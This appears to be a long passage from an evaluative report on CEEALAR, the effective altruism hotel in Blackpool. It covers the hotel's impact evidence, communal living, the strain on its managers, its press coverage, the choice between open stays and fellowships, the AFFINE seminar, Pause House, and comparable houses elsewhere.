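Public criticism may also have been too gentle. In November 2019 a commenter under the EA Hotel's list of outputs wrote that criticising the hotel felt antisocial, because some residents might lose their home if it ran out of money. Another agreed that supporters were probably easier to hear than sceptics. Colbourn replied that people were not much more emotionally invested in the hotel than in other new projects, but accepted that criticism is often seen as antisocial.

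The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Many residents were ambitious, interested in AI safety and ready to leave a job or university before they arrived, so some would have succeeded anyway. CEEALAR could learn more by following people it accepted who did not come, for example because of a visa problem or because building work closed the hotel in 2022. They would not be a perfect match, but their careers would be a better guide than residents' guesses about what they would have done without the hotel.

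### The plan to follow former residents

CEEALAR has acknowledged most of these problems. In 2019 its managers met guests every two weeks and surveyed them monthly, but said it was too early to judge projects by people at the start of their careers. They hoped to later measure how much residents changed their career plans, using a method from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and how much more they donated. The hotel lost contact with many former residents during the pandemic. A person who had worked with the charity for several years also said that fundraising took up much of the staff's and trustees' time.

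In 2024 CEEALAR promised an annual impact report. The trustees' report of August 2025 still referred readers to the impact page, which has selected examples but no success rate. In November 2025 CEEALAR announced a more detailed plan for 2026. The charity would survey former residents 6, 12 and 24 months after they left, track their careers and new projects, and calculate the cost of each outcome so that donors could compare the hotel with other programmes.

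CEEALAR does not appear to have published any results from these surveys. If it started with people who left in January 2026, their six-month answers were due in July 2026, their 12-month answers are due in January 2027, and their 24-month answers are due in January 2028. The results will be most useful if CEEALAR publishes the response rate and includes people who left the field. It could also ask residents on arrival what they would do if they could not stay, before they have any reason to credit the hotel with their success.

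## Living, working and being assessed in the same house

The managers of the Blackpool hotel assess residents' work, help settle their conflicts and decide whether they can stay longer. Most residents who have written about living there enjoyed it and thought that living with the others helped them work. Critics worried about what could happen when a small group of like-minded people depended on one host for housing, food and approval. The charity says most of its serious failures have harmed staff.

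### Daily life

In January 2020 the EA Hotel published about a hundred photographs of its first 20 months. Many residents worked together in the bar, sometimes late into the night, but most stopped at seven for a communal vegan dinner. After dinner someone might give a talk, and residents had recently started weekly sessions of very short talks and discussions of a set article. On Fridays they met to plan the next week's events.

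At weekends they played board games and poker, sang karaoke and walked on the beach. Some drove to the Lake District, around two hours away, where they climbed Scafell Pike and abandoned another walk in torrential rain. The hotel kept plenty of earplugs because young gulls were noisy on the rooftops at night. By 2024 CEEALAR had added private studies, small meeting rooms and a home gym.

One resident stayed for about six months after a year of near-isolation during the pandemic. They remembered Blackpool as grimy and dull, especially in winter, though the sea and the park were nice. The bedrooms were less comfortable than at home, and the house became less stimulating in summer, when fewer people lived there. But they made at least three close friends and got to know about 20 other people well enough to contact them later. The resident and one friend set up a system to hold each other to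 their plans, which the resident credited with more than five extra hours of focused work and about an hour more exercise a week.

That account is more useful than most of the hotel's published testimonials because it includes the drawbacks. The testimonials also describe the benefits of company. Linda Linsefors said other residents gave her emotional support, and Samuel Knoche thought the social life helped people studying alone avoid depression. Camille Berger, who stayed for a month, valued the silent workspace and motivated colleagues. People who rely on their housemates this much also have more to lose if they fall out with them.

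### The problems Colbourn foresaw

Colbourn wanted the hotel to feel more like a monastery than a party house. In 2018 he hoped that talking about work over dinner would encourage residents to be productive, but he saw that it could have the opposite effect. Those who were procrastinating might dread the conversation and hide in their rooms, or the least productive might become the most sociable and distract everyone else, as he and other regulars at his university's graduate bar had done during his PhD.

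He considered hiring someone to discuss residents' work with them, but thought compulsory meetings would not suit a place meant to reduce stress. He relied mainly on the two-year limit to discourage freeloading. But within a year, the EA Hotel was asking everyone to attend a weekly one-to-one meeting.

Colbourn also thought that people who came because they lacked money or company might be more likely to have mental health problems. He expected friendship to help and saw a case for a full-time counsellor. In its plans for 2026, CEEALAR offered to refer residents to mental health support. Colbourn named severe conflict and abuse as the strongest reasons for making someone leave. He warned that too inward-looking a group could become "cult-like", and hoped that regular visitors, including some from outside effective altruism, would prevent this.

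### A house of people who agree

Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund was more worried. In spring 2019 he expected the hotel to attract young, dedicated people who wanted guidance and would be easy targets for anyone seeking influence over them. Other residents might resent the movement because its organisations had not offered them jobs or grants. He thought disputes with the rest of the movement would be harder to settle if these people lived together far from everyone else. He added that very committed groups can lead people to take drastic steps they later regret, although he usually thought the benefits were worth that risk.

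Colbourn answered that residents were 28 on average, ranging from 20 to 40, and that he was wary of anyone who wanted too much influence. A former resident wrote that most people there had been in the movement for a while and had already formed their views. Residents also came and went often. The former resident had felt more cut off at home in Australia than in Blackpool.

These replies are fairly convincing about isolation from the movement, but residents could keep in close touch with effective altruists elsewhere and still seldom meet anyone who disagreed with them. Edward Wise, for example, said the community at the hotel had encouraged him to focus on the future and pursue a career reducing risks to human survival. Supporters would see that as a success, though a critic might think he had adopted the opinions of the people he lived with. He did not describe any pressure, and people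 often change their minds at university too. But the range of opinion among residents has probably narrowed since 2019, because almost all recent applicants work on global catastrophic risks.

Residents have had some contact with the town. In the early years, most of those who liked exercise joined a nearby gym, and a commenter on a progress report by CEEALAR (2024) fondly recalled winning a competition at Blackpool Library. Neither example suggests that many residents had close friends there.

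Some people would have found the house difficult for practical reasons. Under the 2018 plans, residents could buy non-vegan food, but could not fry it or cook it in a pot. Partners who did not do effective altruism work had to pay towards their costs. Some of the stairs and floors tilted by about five degrees, which could be a problem for anyone with limited mobility. Colbourn also advised people who needed to keep their address private not to stay long. In late 2025 CEEALAR accepted that it needed to improve the building to attract people used to more comfort.

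CEEALAR does not appear to have published figures on the gender balance of its residents. Judging by first names, two of the 16 people named in the January 2020 testimonials were women. The hotel chose those testimonials, and names are an imperfect guide to gender, so the share of women among residents may have been higher. A woman deciding whether to live there, perhaps in a shared room, would have good reason to ask about the gender balance.

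### Depending on the people who assess you

CEEALAR's case for staged support depends on staff knowing residents well, which leaves residents with little privacy. According to its November 2025 appeal, staff see how each person's character develops day to day, and offer support with wellbeing, relationships and emotional growth.

A resident whose stay at the hotel is not extended loses a bed, a desk, meals and daily company at once. Staff consider each person's contribution to the community when they decide on extensions, so a resident who prefers to eat alone or complains about a housemate may worry about how it will look, and someone who is depressed may hide it from the people best placed to help. By comparison, an employee can usually go home at the end of the day, and few landlords take an interest in a tenant's research.

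Short stays keep residents from spending years in the same small group, but they also add to the pressure of being assessed. Someone whose initial stay is six weeks has to start thinking about the next decision on their stay almost as soon as they arrive.

The assessments could also affect residents after they leave. CEEALAR planned to offer partner organisations first access to its "pre-vetted" residents for jobs, grants and training programmes, using what staff had learned from living with them. A recommendation could be very valuable to someone with no track record, but a poor assessment could count against a resident elsewhere. It is unclear whether residents can read what staff write about them, correct it or stop staff from sharing it.

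One supporter of the appeal valued CEEALAR as a place where people could work without constantly performing for funders. If managers assess residents closely, residents might perform for them instead. CEEALAR says residents can try something, fail and change direction without losing their livelihood, but it requires clear evidence before extending a stay. These policies are compatible only if staff are willing to extend the stay of someone whose project failed for good reasons.

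Commenters on the EA Hotel's emergency appeal (2019) discussed the risks of communal living. One pointed out that a couple who broke up might both stay, whereas in an ordinary shared flat one would probably move out. Another wanted effective altruism to become more like a professional association, and thought that living with a boss, colleague or funder carried predictable risks. A defender of the hotel replied that conferences have problems too, since people who have an awkward encounter may have to wait a year to meet again.

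Colbourn compared the hotel to university accommodation, but university students can take a complaint to a separate office and seldom live with the people who mark their work.

### Rules, complaints and the public record

In 2018 Colbourn planned a code of conduct and a conflict resolution procedure, both adapted from the EA Global conferences. Residents and staff would have to agree to them at the start. He also proposed a contract requiring the hotel to house and feed its non-paying residents, and a seat for a residents' representative on a board of five trustees. It is unclear how much of this survives. Even a contract would have been of limited use during the November 2019 funding emergency.

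By then one manager was responsible for helping to choose residents, advising them on their work, keeping up morale and resolving conflicts. A resident with a complaint against that manager would have needed to take it to someone else. The trustees oversee the staff and have discretion over how to spend CEEALAR's funds, but they are the charity's only members, so residents cannot vote them out. Their chair, Colbourn, is the hotel's main backer. A published appeals process and a named contact with no role in admissions or extensions would each make it easier to complain.

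In November 2025 a friend of the director, Attila Ujvari, wrote that the living and working areas were so well separated that they might as well have been in different buildings. This makes it easier to stop work at the end of the day, but residents still have the same managers at home and at work.

The same friend did not know of any serious problem caused by mixing the two. In 2023 CEEALAR's operations manager, David, had already told a potential donor on Manifund that other community projects had faced far more serious problems than CEEALAR had in its five-year history. The charity's Manifund appeal, which it updated in 2024, also said there had been no acute crisis or scandal in five years, and that residents were overwhelmingly positive about the culture.

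None of these statements is independent. David said that most of the charity's serious failures had affected staff rather than guests, which suggests that a few affected guests, but he did not describe those. No former resident or journalist appears to have publicly reported a serious incident among residents. This is some reassurance, since hundreds of people have stayed there and members of the movement often discuss such matters online. It is not conclusive, because people who have been harmed may prefer not to write about it, and some supporters already felt that criticising the hotel was antisocial.

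The best-documented outside concern was about the staffing issue that EA Grants mentioned when it refused to fund the hotel in 2019. Colbourn said he had taken advice from prominent people in the movement and believed he had dealt with the issue properly. Julia, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that she had repeatedly told him about a situation she considered a problem. After they talked again, she clarified that she did not think anything had gone badly wrong. Neither made the details public.

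### The strain on managers

When Colbourn announced the hotel in 2018, Gregory Lewis doubted that it would find a good manager. The movement was already short of people with the necessary skills, and the salary of £20,000 was just over half what he thought similar jobs paid in the private sector. He expected the manager to do hard, uninspiring work in a depressed seaside town while the residents enjoyed most of the benefits.

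Another reader had found it very difficult to organise housing and meals for 25 people on a weekend retreat, and had made significant mistakes. Others suggested hiring an experienced hotel manager from Blackpool and asking someone else to mentor the residents. Colbourn worried that an outsider would see the work as just a job and leave part-time volunteers to direct the project. He pointed out that the manager would also get free board and lodging, and said he would split the role if necessary.

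Lewis turned out to be largely right. In spring 2019 Toon Alfrink was managing the hotel part-time while running RAISE, and was due to leave in a couple of months. One resident did most of the cooking and washing-up. The lack of secure funding held up the search for a full-time replacement.

Later that year the hotel divided the work between a community and projects manager and an operations manager. Denisa Pop, who also wrote one of the residents' testimonials, temporarily served as community and projects manager. Promoting residents was a practical way to find managers who understood the house, but it could leave other residents answering to a former housemate.

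The division left both jobs broad. CEEALAR advertised for an operations manager who would make sure the managers missed no tasks between them, cover for colleagues on holiday and deal with whatever else came up. The job required no particular experience or qualifications. This widened the pool of applicants, but an inexperienced person might find it hard to run an old building, manage a budget and know when to turn down extra work.

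In 2023 David wrote that burnout had been a problem for the people who kept CEEALAR going. The charity later described how burnout could spread in a "failure cascade". If CEEALAR could not fill an important post, the remaining staff would take on the extra work, burn out and leave, taking much of their knowledge of the place with them. The charity thought this was about as likely as a long closure for major repairs.

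CEEALAR did not say how many people had burned out or how long managers usually stayed. A full-time, paid director should ease the pressure, but the new programmes and surveys planned for 2026 would add work for a small staff that also had to run the house.

### Press and reputation

Colbourn believed that *The Economist* learned of the hotel from Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*. Alexander had joked that a beach resort in northern England was "exactly as fun as it sounds". The Economist's *"Effective altruists" aim to change the world from a Blackpool hotel* (2018) listed the town's attractions as low costs and a high chance of surviving a catastrophe. The point about survival came from Colbourn's own proposal, which suggested using the cellars as a nuclear bunker and charging outsiders £1 a day for the right to move in after a disaster. Colbourn was on holiday when the journalist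 got in touch, and heard about the article three days before the magazine went to press.

The reporter from *The Times* had booked a telephone call but turned up at the door at that time instead. Colbourn said he let her in to have some control over the story, because she told him she would write about the hotel anyway. Her article was teasing but friendly. She described garish 1980s carpets, crooked stairs, bunk beds and a to-do list that included curing cancer. She compared the place to "a youth hostel for geniuses", but wrote that most guests were scientists, mathematicians and technology experts looking for practical solutions. Nuño Sempere, a 19-year-old guest from Madrid, reposted the text as *EA Hotel (of which I was a guest) mentioned in The Times*.

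Jonas Vollmer thought the hotel had handled the press better than many new organisations, but considerably worse than most effective altruism groups would have by 2019. Colbourn, overwhelmed by interest in the hotel, had missed a meeting with a professional communications adviser because he overlooked an email. He then refused television and radio interviews, partly because he feared mass media would distort the movement's ideas. His friends and family thought he was crazy to refuse, and he was not entirely sure he was right.

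Habryka did not mind the hotel looking strange, and thought effective altruism was generally too cautious about looking strange. But he feared that news of free housing would attract people who did not share the movement's aims. Colbourn was surprised by how few outsiders applied, even after the newspaper coverage.

The shabby building may even have helped the hotel's reputation, since anyone who saw the bunk beds could tell that donors were not paying for luxury. The newsletter Thoughts in Between called the hotel "fascinating" and remarked on how little it cost per person. Low costs and worn carpets are reasonable evidence that the founder and residents were sincere, but they don't show whether the residents' work was good.

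A serious incident between residents would badly damage the hotel's reputation. Colbourn had heard it suggested that foundations should leave funding the hotel to individual donors for this reason, but at least four foundations have funded it since.

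## Open-ended stays or a set programme

Until 2025 the hotel had no formal programme of its own. Residents chose their projects, and CEEALAR wrote that the good results had come about "organically". In its November 2025 appeal on the EA Forum, CEEALAR said it was unsure how far to continue in this way. It asked readers whether to prioritise open-ended residencies or structured programmes with a curriculum, milestones and a cohort that starts and finishes together.

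Nineteen people voted in the poll by marking a position on a sliding scale. Four explained their votes, two on each side. Sasha Cooper, the former trustee, doubted that the poll would reveal much, because he and another commenter, Chris Leong, had voted near opposite ends and still largely agreed. Cooper was happy for the hotel to run occasional courses, as long as they did not replace open stays. Leong wanted the hotel to try a course so that it could learn from it.

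### The plans for 2026

The largest plan was the three-month AI safety fellowship, for up to 15 people with backgrounds in policy, law, operations or technical work. Fellows would have mentors and hear talks from experts, with time left for unplanned collaboration. The two hackathons would each last at least a week. CEEALAR would design them with sponsors and keep supporting the most promising teams afterwards.

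It hoped to sign agreements with at least five other organisations. A partner could run its own course in Blackpool while the hotel provided meals and beds, supply the teaching for a joint course, lend mentors, or send people who needed somewhere quiet to finish a project.

Ordinary residencies would also continue. Fifteen fellows staying for three months would use 45 resident-months, about 14% of the yearly capacity of a hotel with 27 places. They would fill more than half the places during those months, but the hotel had room for both kinds of stay over a year. The small staff's time was probably a tighter limit than space.

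### What took place

CEEALAR does not appear to have started the fellowship by autumn 2026, and it does not seem to have published a call for fellows or a list of mentors. In April its application page listed only grantee and patron stays. CEEALAR wrote there that it was building programmes for groups arriving together, but it still wanted applicants who would do well with "autonomy and light structure".

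There is no public record of the extended hackathons either. The hotel had previously hosted weekend hackathons run by Apart Research, which holds such events on AI safety. CEEALAR's *AI Policy Hackathon*, organised with Johns Hopkins University, had six registrations on its event page, and CEEALAR's *AI Safety Entrepreneurship Hackathon* had four. Residents may have joined without registering. A third, CEEALAR's *Economics of Transformative AI Hackathon*, was due to run from 25 to 27 April 2025. The four-day event that the AISafety.com team planned for September 2026 was longer, but still well short of a week.

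Outside groups organised the events on record for 2026. The February retreat for fundraisers, for example, resembled the first kind of partnership CEEALAR had described. According to *Effective Giving Organisers Retreat UK*, participants would lead most of the sessions, and the head of One for the World, a charity that encourages giving, would speak online. The hotel's staff have little to do for this kind of event. A three-month fellowship needs mentors and dates fixed well in advance, which would have been hard to arrange when CEEALAR had enough money for four months.

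### The case for leaving people alone

The fullest defence of open stays came from a commenter called SecularSquirrel, who thought a set programme would undermine the hotel's main value. SecularSquirrel argued that AI safety already had plenty of fellowships and workshops, but few places for a researcher whose idea would take months to show results, or for someone who needed company and time to decide what to do. The commenter thought donors should fund the hotel's willingness to trust such people.

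SecularSquirrel accepted that some residents would slack off, arguing that the hotel did not have to be right about everyone and could rely on the law of large numbers if it kept costs low and took more people. This is only partly right, because having more residents makes it more likely that one of them will do something exceptional, but the law of large numbers makes the average result more predictable without improving it.

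SecularSquirrel also gave the example of a career changer who could not afford a three-month unpaid fellowship. This is a good objection to many programmes, but it is weaker against a fellowship at the hotel, where free or cheap lodging would remove much of the cost.

Some of the hotel's best-known results were unplanned, which supports the case for open stays. The organisers of ML4Good UK met there without any programme to introduce them, and Linda Linsefors helped with a workshop and discovered that she liked running events. But the hotel has never had a cohort with mentors, so nobody knows how often one would have produced something similar.

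CEEALAR replied to SecularSquirrel that it did not want to copy other programmes. It thought giving people space was useful, but that it could do better.

### The case for a programme

A commenter called gergo thought the choice depended on how self-directed a person was. In gergo's view, someone already working full-time on a project would gain little from a course, while people changing careers, especially younger ones, would gain more.

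CEEALAR agreed. It said that some residents don't make progress with too little structure, while too much would deprive them of long stretches of concentrated work. It proposed regular meetings, mentors and someone to hold each resident to their plans, with the amount of help depending on the person. Most of this would be possible without a fellowship. The hotel had already tried weekly one-to-one meetings in 2019.

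The other argument, from gergo, was that a self-contained programme gives funders a clearer idea of what they are paying for. CEEALAR agreed with this too. It wrote that subsidised housing for self-directed people was "vague and hard to evaluate", whereas a funder could measure a fellowship of three to six months, and said this was why it was building towards a fellowship. In a reply to Cooper, however, it said it did not yet have the answer and wanted the community's opinion. The staff seem to have been leaning towards structure before the vote, though they had not settled how much.

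A fellowship is easier to describe in a grant application, but it would take longer to show that it works. Suppose that half of ordinary residents go on to a job in the field, and that CEEALAR runs a fellowship for 12 people that makes no difference. There would still be a 19% chance that eight or more of them found such jobs, which would look like a success. Leong was right that the hotel would learn from trying a course, but a single cohort would mostly show whether it could recruit mentors and keep people engaged. To compare the results with those of open stays, it would need several cohorts and similar applicants in both groups.

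### A "knock-off MATS"

Leong worried that the fellowship might become a "knock-off MATS". MATS is a mentored training programme in AI safety that turns away many capable applicants. CEEALAR replied that it did not want to duplicate anything and hoped to find a group whose needs nobody was meeting. It admitted that it had not yet done the market research.

Others thought a programme modelled on MATS would be welcome. One commenter pointed out that the bar for MATS had become very high, so a similar programme would let people who had narrowly missed getting in show they could do valuable work. Ryan, who appears to have been writing for MATS, agreed and offered resources and accreditation to anyone who wanted to launch a version in Blackpool. CEEALAR promised to contact him the following week. Neither side seems to have announced an agreement since.

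Another commenter asked readers to imagine that they could instantly create a second MATS, just as good as the first, and said they would surely want to. The commenter believed that MATS had recently received more than $30 million, so a small new programme would not leave it short of money. The commenter added that careers advice had improved when other organisations joined 80,000 Hours in offering it. Someone else objected that each of the newcomers had found its own niche, such as advising people in mid-career. The commenter replied that they still overlapped, and that there were many talented people whom no organisation had reached.

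The commenter said this argument holds only if the copy is good and funders have more money for such work than they can place. If MATS were short of money, the commenter would rather support it than a similar programme at an earlier stage. The Blackpool hotel had struggled for years to get grants, so plentiful funding for MATS did not mean the hotel could get funded too. The hotel also lacked the experienced mentors who are the main attraction of MATS. A partnership could supply them, so Ryan's offer matters more than originality.

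### From any cause to existential risk

While CEEALAR was considering more structure, it was accepting a narrower range of work. In 2018 a resident could work on almost anything connected with effective altruism. CEEALAR's older website text, still online in September 2025, kept that broad scope. In that text, CEEALAR judged longer stays against a donation to GiveDirectly, a test that an applicant working on poverty could pass.

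In 2024 CEEALAR shifted its focus to global catastrophic risks, limiting a call for residents to work that would reduce them. It concentrated on AI safety for its "AI Winter" later that year. By April 2026 it was describing the grantee residency as a place for "working on existential risk reduction".

An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term that also includes disasters people would recover from. The last change may be mostly in wording, since CEEALAR still lists catastrophic risks and longtermism among the subjects it accepts. People who work on other causes can come as paying patrons or with a visiting group. The February retreat, for example, was open to fundraisers for every cause.

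Funders' preferences explain part of this. After its failed grant application in 2023, CEEALAR was looking for new donors and revising how it described its purpose. One reader of its published theory of change said that a narrower project would be easier for funders to evaluate, regardless of which causes mattered most. The reader also thought that strong applicants would want housemates with the same interests, and suggested replacing "EA" in the charity's name with "GCR", for global catastrophic risk.

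But nearly all recent applicants already worked on these risks, so the new rule probably turned few of them away. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which funded CEEALAR for 2025, supports the movement in general and had no obvious reason to insist on AI safety. Most likely, applicants and funders had both moved towards the same subject, and CEEALAR, needing money, turned an existing trend into a rule. The rule may then have discouraged others from applying.

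Cooper objected that giving up open stays for structured programmes would commit the hotel too strongly to one view of how soon very powerful AI will arrive. He called the fear of an AI catastrophe in the next few years a niche belief even among effective altruists. He said the hotel could follow the funding for now and change direction if the world did not end in 2027, but he did not want it to commit permanently.

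CEEALAR answered that it was not adopting short timelines and would remain "roughly cause-neutral". The terms it published five months later are hard to reconcile with rough cause-neutrality. Its record on timelines is mixed. In an earlier call for applicants, CEEALAR had addressed people who expected artificial general intelligence soon, and offered free lodging, food and a stipend for work towards a worldwide halt to its development. But someone who expects such systems in 2050 can also think that safety research should start now, and people who fear that little time is left do not always favour short courses.

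### The AFFINE seminar and the fellowship that was meant to follow

AFFINE brings people together to study the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It was founded by Mateusz Bagiński, who moved into alignment research from cognitive science, and Attila Ujvari, director of the Blackpool hotel, helped to design the programme. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (AFFINE, 2026) sets out a plan for about 35 people to spend a month at a country house in the Czech Republic. About ten of them would then receive grants to continue for another 11 months in several places, including the hotel.

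Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment for about seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the long second stage was essential. In his experience, people need years to learn how to approach the central problems, and they get little feedback while doing so. He thought much of what they learned in a month could be wasted without further support. Paul Rapoport, who had taken part in MATS, backed the seminar but feared that people might become exhausted or lose interest over a full year.

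Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, doubted that time and reading would be enough. His students kept escaping into easier work, such as studying linear algebra, because it was hard but the path was clear. Bagiński replied that the organisers knew about this problem and would try to teach the missing skills, though he did not expect most participants to learn them. Mayer's criticism applies equally to the hotel, where many residents have come for self-study and can spend months meeting every milestone without attempting the question that brought them there.

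The seminar would cost $179,520. Another $60,000 or so would pay for a minimal fellowship, while a full fellowship would bring the total to about $1.6 million. One of the organisers, plex, expected the minimal version to house three to seven fellows at the hotel with very small stipends, and conceded that it would probably miss many of the best applicants. Even that was optimistic, because at the hotel's budgeted cost for 2026, with 20 residents, $60,000 would cover about 40 resident-months. That is enough for fewer than four people to stay 11 months, with nothing left for stipends. The full version would cost about $13,000 a month for each of ten fellows, presumably including mentors and staff.

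A private donor paid for the seminar in February 2026, and 30 people took part that spring. According to AFFINE, each week had four days of planned talks and workshops and two days of sessions run by the participants. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but AFFINE wrote in its retrospective that they did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The prospect of a fellowship may have encouraged this, since the organisers had planned to choose fellows partly by how well they worked with others.

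One participant, commenting on AFFINE's post on the forum LessWrong, recalled a compulsory meeting halfway through the seminar at which the organisers told everyone to stop producing presentable results and think about the actual problem. The organisers believed that such plain instruction worked in the end, but said they could not measure its effect. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Next time, the organisers want to set a clearer purpose from the start and schedule fewer activities.

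CEEALAR could face the same difficulty with residents hoping for an extension. Richard Ngo, one of the seminar's mentors, also warned that choosing "decent team players" was a bad way to find outstanding scientists and might exclude the most interesting candidates. CEEALAR runs a similar risk when it weighs residents' contribution to the community.

The fellowship had not started a month after the seminar. AFFINE was then planning a second seminar for January and still hoped to set up something longer. Its three core organisers were asking for two months' pay at the minimum wage, which suggests that they did not have $60,000 for fellows, let alone $1.4 million. No participant appears to have moved to Blackpool as an AFFINE fellow. The known connections are from the hotel to the seminar, where two former residents, Linda Linsefors and Justin Shovelain, were mentors.

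## Other houses built on the same idea

Seven years after opening the hotel, Colbourn started another free house next door in Blackpool. The nearest equivalents elsewhere have charged rent, offered fellowships of a few months, or never opened. Nobody else is known to have spent years running a house where independent researchers live for free and choose their own work, so it is hard to tell how much the model depends on Colbourn.

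### Pause House

In *Pause House, Blackpool*, Colbourn (2025) invited people to live in a 12-bedroom building and campaign for a worldwide halt to the development of artificial general intelligence. He published the invitation that October, a few months after the hotel's new director took over. Residents get a free room and vegan food, plus £50 a week if they need it, but those with an income pay £20 a day, which Colbourn described as roughly cost price. Residents commit at least 20 hours a week to campaigning or raising public awareness.

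These terms are closer to the hotel's 2018 terms than to its current ones, since Colbourn did not announce a maximum stay or a sliding scale of charges. But he asks Pause House residents to work a set number of hours on one cause, whereas in 2018 he asked hotel residents only to promise to try to do good. The Pause House requirement could make it hard for residents to change their minds, because anyone who stopped believing in a pause would lose their reason for living there.

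At £20 a day, a resident costs £600 for thirty days, a third less than the hotel spent on each grantee in 2023/24. Colbourn did not explain what the figure covers, and it may leave out the building and his own time. A resident who also receives the stipend costs £190 a week. That is £9.50 an hour for someone who works the minimum 20 hours, and half that for someone who campaigns full-time. The adult minimum wage at the time was £12.21.

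Colbourn suggested that residents write to politicians and journalists, make short clips from podcasts, answer posts on social media, hand out flyers on the promenade or hold local meetings. People could do most of this from anywhere, so a cheap town suits it. Blackpool is less convenient than London for meeting members of Parliament or joining large demonstrations. In February 2026 PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, helped organise a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. There appears to be no public record of whether Pause House residents took part.

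There is almost no public record of the house. One person, apparently a resident, commented under the announcement that it was great to live there and that having the hotel next door helped "massively" because the two shared facilities and experience. Colbourn does not seem to have published a list of residents or an account of their work in 2026, and it is unclear how many of the 12 rooms have been occupied.

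### Campaigning and charity law

In England and Wales, an organisation whose purpose is to change the law or government policy cannot be a charity. A charity can campaign for such a change as a way of achieving its charitable purposes, but it cannot support a political party.

CEEALAR tried to work within these limits in 2023, when it invited people to stay at the hotel and work towards a moratorium on artificial general intelligence. It reasoned that preventing human extinction would count as saving lives, which is a charitable purpose, and compared this work to that of climate charities. Residents could organise petitions, advertisements and protests, or draft rules such as limits on the computing power used to train AI systems. They were not to single out parties or politicians for criticism or be needlessly provocative, and protest organisers should require participants to follow a code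 of conduct. The charity reserved the right to withdraw support from people who strayed outside its purposes or might damage its reputation.

Colbourn did not give these restrictions as his reason for opening a separate house. Still, if he pays for Pause House privately, as he appears to, its residents can criticise a minister by name without putting a charity at risk. The arrangement also gives him a conflict of interest, because he chairs the charity's trustees, who must make sure the charity does not subsidise political work through anything the two houses share.

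### The Berlin Hub

In April 2022 Severin Seehrich and Laura Cerisier announced a plan to open a copy of CEEALAR in Berlin. Seehrich was staying at CEEALAR to learn how it worked, Cerisier had helped manage the community there, and Colbourn was one of their advisers. They wanted to rent a building with 15 to 25 bedrooms for two or three years, near an office that local effective altruists already shared.

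Seehrich thought the hotel made good use of cheap housing but less use of having its residents live together. During his first three months in Blackpool, he found that people mostly worked on their own projects and only occasionally exchanged feedback or planned something together. Another former guest agreed that there was less collaboration than one might hope for. Seehrich planned to choose people whose interests overlapped, with advice from established researchers. He admitted that the group might end up thinking alike, but hoped visiting scholars and public events would prevent this.

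He also planned two protections for residents. Someone from outside would interview them at least once a year, and a fund would pay for temporary accommodation if they wanted to leave. Either would also help residents in Blackpool.

The project had €120,000 from one private donor and a loose promise of €40,000 a year from another. Seehrich estimated that the price of Colbourn's hotel would cover one to four years' rent in Berlin. Buying a suitable building would cost from €1 million in the surrounding countryside to €12 million in more central districts. Even the lowest price was more than six times what Colbourn had paid. The founders therefore planned to charge rent by default, and expected to attract people with some savings or a research grant. Seehrich had also heard that the movement's main funders were suspicious of free stays, so charging rent might make it easier to raise money.

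The founders found a suitable house, but landlords were reluctant to rent to a charity that did not yet exist and had anonymous cryptocurrency donors. Registering the charity could take another six months. Meanwhile, cryptocurrency prices crashed and one of the donors lost heavily. The founders could not have withdrawn the money earlier because the charity's paperwork was incomplete. The remaining money would have paid for only eight to ten bedrooms.

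Seehrich and Cerisier postponed the opening to 2023. Then another group opened a house for longtermists in Berlin, and FTX collapsed. The two halted the project because they concluded that a second house would add much less and that scarce money should go to existing places.

Seehrich mainly regretted planning so much before trying anything. He wished they had held a few retreats, found five to ten people who got on well and rented a flat with them. That would have spared them the charity paperwork and most of the fundraising. He also thought they had lost months by planning from Blackpool, when they could have been making friends and finding landlords in Berlin. Colbourn did start without a charity, but he owned his building, so he could let people move in two years before the charity was registered.

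This is good advice for anyone starting a shared house, but it does not solve the problem Colbourn set out to solve, because people who can rent a flat together can already afford somewhere to live.

### Aurea

Aurea was the first of these houses to open. According to Seehrich, it grew out of a private flat whose residents liked living together and decided to expand. It came to occupy two flats 200 metres apart in Friedrichshain, a busy part of Berlin. Aurea was a non-profit project, and residents covered its costs by paying €400 to €1,200 a month for a bedroom, bills, household supplies and weekly cleaning.

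Someone in the cheapest room could have lived there for roughly £550 a month including food, at no cost to donors, compared with the £910 a month that the hotel spent on each grantee in 2023/24. Presumably few of the rooms were that cheap, and a person with no income could not have afforded even those.

Applicants for a long stay lived in Aurea for a trial month, then the residents met and decided by consensus whether to let them stay. At the hotel, staff make this decision. Housemates know better than an outside assessor whether someone is pleasant to live with, but they may be poor judges of the person's research. Aurea's residents did not need to judge research, since no donor was paying for it. The house was open to founders, artists and students as well as researchers.

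Aurea and Æthos Berlin invited ambitious people in biotechnology, finance, AI and longevity research to a dinner, which 19 attended (*Aurea x Æthos Berlin*, undated invitation). It is unclear whether Aurea still operates.

### Cavendish Labs

In January 2023 Cavendish Labs announced a research institute in Cavendish, Vermont, whose members would live and work on different floors of one building. Some of the founders had stayed in Vermont during the pandemic and liked it. The founders chose the state for its scenery, low cost of living and location a few hours from Boston, New York and Montreal. To reduce the risk of isolation, they promised to visit Boston at least once a month and to invite a changing group of researchers to stay.

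Unlike the hotel, the institute had its own research interests. Its members wanted to find ways to guarantee the behaviour of AI systems that learn by trial and error. They also planned to study far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that might disinfect the air in occupied rooms, and to develop a cheap test for many viruses.

For the second half of 2023, Cavendish Labs offered fellowships with free food and housing and $1,500 a month. Applicants needed a technical background but no experience in AI safety or biosecurity. The stipend alone, worth about £1,200 a month, was about as much as the hotel's total spending per grantee, which was between £1,135 and £1,460 a month in the year to October 2023. Cavendish Labs believed that foreign visitors without permission to work could do independent research there but could receive only travel, food and housing, so their terms would have been much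 the same as those of residents in Blackpool.

It is unclear who paid for the institute, how many fellows came or whether it is still running.

### Shared houses without a subsidy

Most people in the movement who live together split the rent on an ordinary house or flat. In *The EA case for an EA Group House*, Baik (2026) described starting one such house in New York and another in San Francisco, and called it easy. For one house, Baik looked for a place with at least four bedrooms near public transport, then advertised the rooms in the movement's Facebook groups and elsewhere. For the other, Baik found two people first, and they searched together. Baik interviewed candidates and chose housemates by personal preference.

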